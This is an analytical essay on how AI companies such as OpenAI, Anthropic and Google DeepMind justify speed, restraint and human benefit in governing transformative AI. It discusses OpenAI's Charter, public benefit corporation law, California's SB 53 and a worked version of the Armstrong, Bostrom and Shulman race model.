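# How AI organisations justify speed, restraint and human benefit in governing transformative AI

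## The three framings and the decisions they lead to

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind are among the companies that hope to build it, and they publish their views on how to govern it in charters, essays, safety policies and proposals for new laws. Most of these texts use one or more of three framings. In the speed framing, delay is the main danger, and building fast and at scale is the responsible course. In the restraint framing, capabilities must not advance faster than safeguards, and development should slow or stop when they do. In the human-benefit framing, people should choose what to build based on what purpose the AI serves and for whom.

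The three framings conflict when a company has to decide whether to release a particular model by a particular date, though they are easy to combine in a general statement of principle.

### What the companies are trying to build

The term "transformative AI" comes from a funder. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which explained where philanthropic money might go, Karnofsky applied it to future AI that brings on a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He defined it by effects rather than abilities so that it would cover a system that upends the economy while lacking much of what humans can do. This makes the term vague, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like,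 even if AI outperforms people at a wide range of jobs. Forecasters often put a number on the change, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work, but organisations define it differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each use a definition fitted to their own roadmap and their own account of the risks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and adds that the first such system will already be superhuman at many of them. OpenAI's charter defines it by economic value instead. Until a company picks a definition, a promise to do something "when AGI arrives" commits it to rather little,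 because the choice can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites a large expert survey with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and of 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Superintelligence is further off. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it as an intellect that far outperforms humans at mental work in "virtually all domains of interest". Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, requiring a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years to work on a single problem. A ban on superintelligence that used their definition would not cover a system that merely equalled human experts in every field.

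A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, defines the term more exactly. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "large" frontier developer must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Computing operations and revenue are both measurable, unlike AGI, but computing power is only a stand-in for danger. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) criticised the use of the same computing threshold in a 2023 US executive order because it equates scale with risk and ignores how people later use a system.

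### What a framing is

The standard account of framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable, to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. These can be grouped into a diagnosis (the problem and its cause), a ranking of values (the moral judgement) and a prescription (the remedy).

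Entman's main example is an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described the safe option as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it. When they described the same option as letting 400 people die, 22 percent did. Both descriptions were accurate. Similarly, a ten-week delay to an AI model can accurately be described as ten weeks without any good the model would do, or as ten weeks in which to repair it. A writer who mentions only one of these has already largely made the case for or against the delay. Entman treats what a frame omits as being as important as what it includes. He also warns that a frame in a text may fail to influence its readers. Whether it influences the company that published the text is a separate question.

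### The framings in their pure form

It helps to start with ideal types, deliberately pure versions against which to compare real organisations.

People who hold the speed framing in its pure form fear stagnation most, including delayed cures, lost growth and a hostile state developing the technology first. They value abundance above all. When in doubt they build, release and correct, and they trust entrepreneurs and markets to decide. "We believe everything good is downstream of growth," wrote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen in the 2023 manifesto that Oldenburg and Papyshev use as their example of this position. The position depends largely on the assumption that people can fix the mistakes of a fast release more easily than they can recover lost time, which is true for most software.

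Advocates of restraint deny that it is true of very capable AI. They fear irreversible errors, such as a model escaping its developer's control or helping someone build a biological weapon. They put survival first and wait when uncertain, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. They want technical experts, outside evaluators and governments to decide. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity, wants an internationally coordinated "off switch" for development. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for slowing down but calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", while the US legislators Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence.

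Supporters of the human-benefit framing fear AI that works exactly as its makers intended but serves the wrong people. They put welfare or justice first, and by default they build nothing until someone can name the purpose and the beneficiaries. They disagree about who should decide, and Microsoft and the Distributed AI Research Institute share little beyond their vocabulary. Microsoft promises a "Humanist Superintelligence" that is "in service of people", but the company itself judges what serves them. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that the debate then becomes one about the roadmap of a specific product. The institute, which studies harms to marginalised communities, would have those communities help formulate the problem, pay them for the work, and let them refuse a system outright.

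Real organisations mix the three framings. Amodei (2026) uses all of them in one sentence of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" or hands the technology to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless. The sentence is reasonable, but it does not show what Anthropic would do if these considerations conflicted.

### An invented case

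In a hypothetical case, a developer has finished training a model. In tests, the model breaks into a simulated water utility's control system without human help in three out of ten attempts. The engineers think a filter to block such use will take ten weeks to build. A rival has announced that it will release a comparable model in four weeks.

Someone reasoning purely from speed would release within the four weeks, with the filter half finished but with close monitoring, and perhaps give utilities access a few days early to look for their own weaknesses. If the rival's model can do the same thing, waiting protects nobody and the developer loses its customers. The developer would first need to establish whether the rival's model can do it, because a release date is not evidence of what a model can do. It would also help to know how quickly utilities repair their systems, since a few days'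 head start would make little difference if they need months.

From the standpoint of restraint, the rival's date is no evidence that the developer's own model is safe. The developer should hold the model for ten weeks or longer, limit its use inside the company, and guard the weights, since anyone who steals these trained numbers has the model itself. It still needs to find out whether three successes in ten against a simulation would carry over to a real plant, and whether the filter holds up against people trying hard to get round it. It would also like to know whether the rival would agree to wait. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines several forms of cooperation, including an agreement to pause once a model crosses a safety threshold. But competitors who jointly restrict output can raise concerns under US antitrust law, and Felstead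 thinks the mere possibility of an investigation may deter them from cooperating. The company's lawyers might therefore well advise against calling the rival.

The rival's abilities also matter to the argument for restraint. A second dangerous model adds less harm once an equally dangerous one is on the market. A developer can plan for this by writing a competitor clause into its policy, which lets it relax a safeguard because of what rivals do. The logic is hard to fault in a single case, but if both companies adopt such a clause, either one's release can satisfy the condition in the other's.

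Someone who starts from human benefit would first ask who needs this model and for what. If the main demand comes from chemists, the developer could offer them a version without network access and delay or cancel the general release. This choice depends on whether engineers can separate the useful abilities from the dangerous one, and on who would be harmed if a water supply were poisoned. It also depends on whether those people have any say, and here Microsoft's version of the human-benefit framing and the Distributed AI Research Institute's would differ again.

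Better forecasting would narrow these disagreements but not end them. Sarma and colleagues make the general point that decision-makers who accept the same forecasts may still choose differently, because they weigh harms against benefits differently and face different constraints.

### How a framing becomes binding

Mission statements bind hardly anyone. Google DeepMind says it is working "to ensure AI benefits everyone". Felstead quotes this and similar declarations from its competitors, and notes that they come from private companies with an incentive to beat one another.

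Corporate form goes a little further. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a chapter of state law dating from 2013, defines a public benefit corporation as a for-profit company that names one or more specific public benefits in its certificate of incorporation. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. Practical Law (2020) points out that the named benefit has no priority over the other two. The directors also owe no duty to the people the benefit is meant to help. The company must report on its progress to stockholders every two years, but it doesn't have to report to the public unless its own rules require it.

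*Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains a July 2026 Delaware ruling on what directors of a public benefit corporation owe their stockholders. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation short of cash, had accepted a rescue that let two lenders raise their stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent, and other stockholders sued. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation, unlike those of an ordinary company, need not seek the best price in a sale of control. It dismissed the claim because the law protects any decision of theirs that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgement would approve it. The corporate form therefore permits restraint but does little to compel it. In the invented case, directors who held the model for ten weeks and lost a great deal of money would very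 probably be safe from their stockholders, but directors who released it the next morning, after reading the test results, might well be safe too.

Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and together they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. In a private company worth $100 billion, a 2 percent stake is worth $2 billion. Listing therefore makes a suit far easier to bring, though not to win. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

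Because so much depends on the directors' judgement, it matters who appoints them and what powers they have. A board can impose the ten-week wait if it learns of the water-utility result before the release and can dismiss the chief executive. Without that information or power, it can do little more than advise.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. It is the first instrument on this list likely to mention anything like the invented case. Without a legal requirement, a developer can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, but Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers in California to write, publish and comply with one. They must also justify any material change within 30 days and make no materially false statement about their compliance. They still choose their own thresholds. An analysis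 for the California Assembly called the approach "very light-touch", and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before.

Contracts can also be binding, but only on the parties to them, and a contract between rivals to hold back their models raises the antitrust problem. A law that let officials block a release would apply to every company in its jurisdiction, including those that had made no promises.

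### Four questions for any such text

A reader can see past most of the rhetoric by asking what triggers action, what action follows, who decides, and what allows an exception. The table applies these four questions to three real texts. One is a trial measure, described in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), under which Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve its successors.

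| Text | Trigger | Action | Who decides | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's statement of purpose, in Felstead | None | None | No one named | None needed |
| Senate Bill 53's duty to report on new models, in AGORA | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | A large developer publishes summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk | The developer, using thresholds it wrote | Redactions, for example for trade secrets or national security |
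| Anthropic's 14-day wait, in Mynavi News | End of training for a model that raises the frontier of capability | No use of the model in research to improve the next generation | Anthropic | Safety and security research, once Anthropic has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally |

Mission statements make promises without specifying what would trigger them, so an organisation can hardly break them. This may be part of their appeal. The entries for the 14-day wait are much more definite, but "raises the frontier" is a judgement, and because the measure is voluntary, that judgement is Anthropic's. Amodei has also proposed a legal version, with a wait of 60 to 90 days that a public agency could extend. This would move part of the decision outside the company, which is probably a bigger change than the extra weeks.

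Neither the duty under California's Senate Bill 53 nor the 14-day wait would by itself settle the invented case. The bill would keep the water-utility model off the market only if the developer's own framework already required that, and the wait restricts research inside the company without changing the release date.

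## 2010 to 2019: founding promises and the fear of a race

In 2010 none of these rules existed, and people who set out to build AGI could offer the public little more than a statement of purpose. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London that November to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. In December 2015 a group that included Sam Altman and Elon Musk announced OpenAI, a nonprofit meant to benefit "humanity as a whole". Both sets of founders worried about who would control AGI. By 2018 OpenAI also worried that developers close to AGI would race each other and skip precautions.

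### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's mission does not say who should benefit. It amounts to a promise of human benefit only if a shortage of intelligence is what holds back progress on everything else, as Hassabis seems to have thought. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article for the magazine *1843*, reports that he told a newspaper he expected AGI to master cancer, climate change and macroeconomics, among other subjects. His main early backer, the investor Peter Thiel, had said in 2009 that his biggest fear for the future was that the Singularity, a runaway self-improvement of machines, would take too long to arrive. Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised, and later gave money to OpenAI as well.

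Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014. A person familiar with the sale told Hodson that the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety ReviewAgreement in the year before the sale. The contract gave an Ethics Board control of any AGI that DeepMind might create, so Google could not take the technology unilaterally. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. If this account is right, the arrangement was much firmer than a mission statement, because it had a trigger and a decision-maker, and Google had signed it. But Hodson relied largely on anonymous sources, and he does not report how the contract defines AGI or who decides whether a system qualifies. Google could accept the board's authority over AGI and still dispute that a particular system was AGI.

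Outsiders saw little of the board. In *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, published three years after the sale, a Guardian journalist was still asking where it was. That October, DeepMind announced an "ethics and society" unit, described in *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017), but its job was to study the effects of new technology rather than to control AGI.

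A contract about future AGI also gave DeepMind little protection for the products it already had. Suleyman ran DeepMind's health division, which was developing Streams, an app to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. In 2016 he wrote that patient data would never be linked to Google's accounts, products or services, and he set up an independent panel to review the division. Mike Bracken, a panel member, left in December 2017, and people familiar with his departure told Hodson that he suspected the panel was window-dressing. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, disagreed, saying members could speak openly because they owed no duty of confidentiality. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent. The episode still suggests that,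 until AGI arrives, ordinary ownership matters more than an agreement about AGI.

### A company without owners

OpenAI's founders tried to avoid the problem of ownership by having no shareholders. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who signed the statement, wrote that human-level AI could do immense good or immense damage. When it came within reach, they wanted there to be a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. In 2017, Altman explained the choice of a nonprofit by saying "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders." Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* later quoted this against him.

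OpenAI's founding statement has lost the word "safely" since 2015. The version now on OpenAI's website calls for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The launch-day copy that Conn (2015) posted for the Future of Life Institute in *OpenAI Announced* has "as is possible safely", as does MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). Without "safely", the only limit on how widely OpenAI should spread AI is what is possible. OpenAI's tax filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reprinted, still mentioned helping the world to build "safe AI technology", but Ebrahim, a management professor, found that the 2024 filing had dropped "safely" from the mission.

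### The Charter, principle by principle

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, after two years of working out its strategy. The Charter states that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. The Charter then sets out four principles.

Under "broadly distributed benefits" in its Charter, OpenAI commits to using any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also declares that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, and that person can normally sue over a breach. Humanity cannot sue, and the Charter appoints nobody to act for it.

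OpenAI does not define "benefit" either. Suppose AGI doubled average income while a tenth of the population permanently lost their livelihoods. People would have benefited on average, but not all of them would have, so a reader could call the mission fulfilled or failed depending on which was meant. If benefit includes a say in how AGI is used, the mission might fail even if everyone became richer.

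The Charter's "Long-term safety" section contains a commitment to do safety research and to encourage other developers to adopt it. It also contains the Charter's best-known promise, to stop competing with a careful rival that is about to reach AGI first.

The Charter justifies speed through its principle of "technical leadership". OpenAI holds that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence what AGI does to society, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This is plausible, since governments and other companies do listen to whoever has the best system. But the Charter gives no evidence for it, and doesn't address the risk that a developer at the cutting edge shows its competitors what is possible and gives them a reason to hurry. This principle is also the easiest of the four to check. OpenAI may never know whether it has benefited all of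 humanity, but it can tell within weeks whether a rival's model is better than its own.

Under "cooperative orientation", OpenAI promises to work with research and policy institutions and to provide public goods. In 2018 that meant publishing most of its research, but OpenAI expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. This was a change from 2015, when the founders treated openness as a large part of how everyone would benefit. A model that helps people write malicious software is a good reason to publish less. Secrecy also protects a commercial lead, however, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a paper was withheld for safety or for commercial advantage.

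### How the Charter defines AGI

OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition has the advantage of referring to something economists measure. Google DeepMind later defined AGI as performing at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which requires someone to draw up a list of tasks.

Every part of the definition in OpenAI's Charter is open to interpretation. "Most" could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid, and these can give different results. A system that did all the work of highly paid professionals might cover a large share of wages but a small share of hours. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best in each field. Physical work counts if somebody pays for it, so a system that did every desk job but could not lay bricks might fall short. Unpaid care for a relative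 apparently does not count. What counts as most work can also change over time, because once a machine does a task almost for free, people pay less for the task and it makes up a smaller share of valuable work. Anyone applying the definition would therefore have to choose a reference year, and OpenAI has not named one in the Charter.

### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if the project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It explains that it is concerned about "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race without time ...". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

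Companies rarely say in advance when they would give up their main ambition, and the sample trigger makes the promise much more specific than "benefits all of humanity". It's still hard to say when OpenAI would be in breach of it. DeepMind was an obvious candidate in 2018. Its founders had sought an ethics board before selling, which suggests shared values, but its owner was one of the world's largest companies, and OpenAI had become a nonprofit to avoid answering to shareholders. OpenAI could sincerely have said that DeepMind was value-aligned or that it wasn't.

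Whether a rival is "close" is no easier to judge. If the rival's researchers put their chance of success within two years at 60 percent and OpenAI put it at 40, the Charter does not specify whose estimate counts. OpenAI would need to know a lot about the rival's unpublished work even to make an estimate, and expert forecasts of comparable milestones differ by decades. The Charter also leaves a gap if OpenAI believes its own chance is better than even, because the promise covers only a project that would get there "before we do".

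The Charter leaves all these judgements to OpenAI by default, although OpenAI is the party that would have to give up the lead. "Assist" could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over staff and computers. A deal in which one of two competitors leaves the market would also raise the antitrust problem Felstead describes. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out OpenAI's principles again but left out the promise, writing only that OpenAI expected periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts".

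### Why a developer might need such a promise

Five years before the Charter, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed mathematically how competition can make careful developers careless. The paper came from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum m, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's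 success as bad as a disaster. The larger m is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on skipping precautions.

Suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor the other's. Both have chosen the same safety level s, so each wins half the time. One team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount d.

- Its chance of winning rises by d/m, which is the probability that the scores were close enough for d to reverse the order.
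- Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. Either team's AI would work with probability s, and if it works the team prefers its own success by e. The expected gain is therefore d × s × e/m.
- In the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to fail by d. The expected loss is d/2.

Neither team wants to change its safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens when s × e/m = 1/2, or s = m/(2e). Safety cannot exceed 1, so the full answer is s = min(1, m/(2e)). Armstrong and colleagues give m/(en) for n teams, with the same ceiling, which matches this result when n is 2.

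With m = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams take complete precautions and the chance is zero. With five teams and e = 1, safety drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

Both teams would do better if both were careful. When m and e are both 1, each team's expected payoff at s = 0.5 is 0.25, because it wins half the time and its AI works half the time. If both took complete precautions, each would get 0.5. But if only one does, the other does best by lowering its own safety to about 0.82. It then wins two-thirds of the races and gets about 0.54, while the careful team gets 0.33. Each team therefore has a reason to reduce its precautions slightly, which gives the other a reason to follow, until each has an expected payoff of 0.25.

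Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more. The table applies their formulas to two teams with m = 1.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. When all teams have full information, the leader's equilibrium safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses 0.3. The runner-up could then get ahead only by lowering its own safety below zero, which is impossible. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the runner-up could overtake it.

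This result weakens the case for the openness that OpenAI promised in 2015, at least where publications let rivals compare their progress. But Armstrong and colleagues hesitate to recommend secrecy, because it can also destroy the trust that teams need for an agreement.

They do recommend merging teams and reducing enmity, and a promise to stop and assist would do both. It turns two competitors into one project, and a company prepared to help a rival win presumably doesn't much mind the rival winning. The promise's weakness is that it covers only value-aligned rivals. OpenAI would mind their success least, so a race against them is already the least dangerous kind. With m = 1 and e = 0.5, two uninformed teams are completely careful even without a promise. The promise would matter more where cutting corners counts for a lot. If m is 0.2, the same two teams choose s = 0.2, and a merger could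 prevent a very likely disaster. The promise doesn't help in either case against a rival that OpenAI distrusts, where e is high.

### Where the model departs from practice

Nobody can measure m or e for real companies, so the percentages are useful for comparing situations but not for forecasting. Several of the assumptions behind them are also false or doubtful.

In the model, the race has a finish line and only the first AI can cause a disaster. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call the case for a definite endpoint speculative. They think AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, as companies in other industries are. A perpetual race still rewards speed, but a company that loses one round can come back in the next, and it can learn from a rival's accident. They also point out that being first is not always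 an advantage, because a later entrant can copy the leader's research and wait until the market and the law are clearer. Some studies find that these benefits often outweigh those of going first.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount. Some work helps with both, because customers want an AI system that reliably follows instructions, and so do people who fear losing control of it. Testing for rare catastrophic misuse is closer to a pure trade of speed for safety, so their model fits it better.

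All the teams in the model also understand the risk equally well. Real developers disagree about it, and the one that underestimates the danger may move fastest even without pressure from the others. In the model, unless m is at least three times e, adding a third team makes two uninformed teams less careful, which would have been an argument against founding OpenAI. But the model's teams differ only in capability. OpenAI's founders were betting that an institution with better motives would behave differently if it led, and the model leaves out such motives. The bet depends on OpenAI keeping those motives under competition, which the model gives reason to doubt.

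Finally, the teams choose once and cannot make binding agreements. They have no customers who might leave after an accident, and no court or regulator can punish them.

### How cooperation could become rational

Askell and her co-authors, all then at OpenAI, started from this last gap. Drug companies also gain from being first, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. The co-authors think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. These pressures are weaker for AI companies. Customers cannot tell how safe a neural network is by inspecting it, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company could pay.

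They define cooperation narrowly, as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. Companies can still compete on everything else. This definition requires far less than the Charter does. A company that would never hand its research to a rival might well agree to test its models to a common standard if the rival did too.

In their account, whether it is rational for a company to keep such an agreement depends on five things: how much the companies trust each other, how much they all gain if everyone cooperates, how much they all lose if nobody does, how much a company loses if it cooperates alone, and how much a company gains by cheating. The two-team example, which they do not use, illustrates the size of these gains and losses. If both teams are careful, each team's payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.5. If only one is careful, its payoff falls to 0.33, while the other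 team gets only about 0.04 more than if both had been careful.

A fixed penalty of 0.05 for anything less than complete precautions would therefore be enough to make care the best response to a careful rival, but not to a careless one. If the rival has chosen s = 0.5, a team that switches to complete precautions gets 0.125, while a team that stays at 0.5 gets 0.20 after the penalty. It is then stable for both teams to take complete precautions, and also for both to stay at 0.5. Which of these occurs depends on what each team expects of the other, so trust belongs on the list even when there are penalties.

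The paper suggests four ways to make cooperation on safety more likely. Companies and others could correct mistaken beliefs about AI development, work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight, and reward those who keep to safety standards. Mistaken beliefs matter because a company that wrongly thinks its rivals are reckless will cut its own precautions. The paper also warns that treating AI companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling, although much of its analysis makes that assumption as a worst case.

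Their reply depends on there being enough time, because reputation, lawsuits and repeated dealings restrain a company that expects to be around for the consequences. They concede that if progress came in one sudden leap, or merely very fast, the contest could look more like a single game than a repeated one. Market feedback and liability would then come too late, and safety would depend on rules that applied before anyone built the system. The case for cooperation is therefore weakest in the situation of most concern in the Charter, a late race with little time left.

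### The capped-profit company

In 2015 OpenAI's donors pledged $1 billion, and its founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years. In March 2019 the organisation announced a new for-profit arm, OpenAI LP. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it had decided to grow much faster than its founders had planned. It said it would need billions of dollars for computing, staff and AI supercomputers.

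The argument rests on the Charter's principle of technical leadership, which holds that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge to shape AGI. That required more computing power than donations were likely to cover, and investors wanted a return. Anyone who accepts the principle will find the rest hard to resist, but those who think OpenAI could have influenced AGI through safety research or by advising governments have no reason to accept the conclusion. The announcement also shows how a commitment to human benefit can become a reason for speed, since by this reasoning slower growth would have put the mission at risk.

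OpenAI's solution was to limit what investors and employees could earn. It negotiated a cap with each of them, and the cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and everything above that would belong to the nonprofit. Microsoft put in $1 billion that year, and Ebrahim reports that the same multiple applied, which would let it receive up to $100 billion.

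A cap this high takes effect only if the company succeeds on a scale that very few companies ever have. Below the cap, investors have the same interest in growth as they would anywhere else. OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create value orders of magnitude greater than it would owe them, in which case the cap would send most of the money to the nonprofit. The cap was a serious answer to the question of who should own the proceeds of AGI, but it had little bearing on how quickly to build it.

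OpenAI gave its nonprofit's board control of the new company to keep investors' interests from overriding the mission. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. OpenAI also repeated that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if that meant "reduced or zero payouts to investors".

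These terms gave the Charter legal weight it had lacked. They also made its undefined words more important, because directors who put the Charter first had to decide for themselves what "benefit" and "value-aligned" meant. Three of the eight directors in March 2019 were employees, including Altman, the chief executive. Another director was Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation was one of the investors. None of this broke the rules, but it left a small group to judge whether the company that some of them ran was still serving its mission. The board used that power in 2023 to dismiss Altman.

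The agreements could not remove OpenAI's need for more money. Investors who had agreed that their interests would not come first could still refuse to invest again, which mattered to a company that needed billions every few years. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024 but never received a seat on the nonprofit's board. Later that year, Ebrahim writes, investors supplied another $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company without caps on profit.

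## 2020 to 2023: Anthropic's founding and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI had been raising money from investors for less than two years when several of its senior researchers left to start a competitor, Anthropic. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, had led the work on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI began selling access to in June 2020. He resigned that December. Anthropic has seven co-founders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is its president. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that all seven are still together.

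### Why the group left

OpenAI announced the departures in friendly terms in December 2020. It said that Amodei shared its goal of responsible AI and that his new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. The project became Anthropic, which had revenue of almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Amodei gave his account in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He denied that the group had left because of Microsoft's investment, or that they had objected to selling GPT-3, which he had helped to do. He said they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how to build powerful AI cautiously and honestly, and that he thought it more productive to pursue his own vision than to keep arguing with someone else's. Neither account mentions a specific decision that the group opposed. Both are probably incomplete, because OpenAI had reason to keep the split polite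 and Amodei was by 2024 running a company that promoted itself as trustworthy.

Anthropic's founders wrote the company's purpose into its certificate of incorporation. Willison (2026) found that the purpose in the 2021 version was to "responsibly develop and maintain" advanced AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions refer instead to humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic has kept the word "responsibly", whereas OpenAI dropped "safely" from its tax filings, but Anthropic's purpose clause doesn't define the word.

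### The argument for building what they feared

Anthropic's founding argument has three steps. The first is that other people will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the probability of disaster depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their models, rather than being fixed, so if many organisations can build such systems, it matters a great deal how each of them does it.

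This premise was more debatable in 2021 than in 2026. Very few organisations could then train a model like GPT-3, and Anthropic's founders had built GPT-3. By starting a second company, they helped create the competition assumed in the argument. They could correctly reply that Google had comparable researchers and far more computers. They could also argue that nobody could have kept the methods secret for long.

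The second step is that safety research needs frontier models. In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic argued that large models differ in kind from small ones, and that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Researchers can't study those problems without such a system. Training one is expensive, so a safety laboratory needs products and investors. OpenAI had used similar reasoning to justify its for-profit arm in 2019.

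Amodei has since said that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. He compares studying them to doing human psychology on bacteria. If he is right, safety research does need powerful models, but Anthropic's early models were of limited use for this research, and the main benefit of building them was to put the company in a good position later.

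The third step is that a careful developer can change how the others behave. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top" and insists that it doesn't mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Competitors can copy safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. They may also have to match its practices to hire good researchers, and the public can supervise the industry better if one company publishes detailed analyses of the risks. Amodei concludes that Anthropic could make AI less dangerous overall than it would be without the company.

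### Does another racer make the race worse?

An obvious objection is that Anthropic added a competitor to a race its founders thought was dangerous. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, with the importance of capability (m) and enmity between teams (e) both set to 1, and no team knowing its own or its rivals' capability, adding a third team lowers every team's safety level from a half to a third and raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. The newcomer would have to reduce enmity between the teams by a third to offset that increase.

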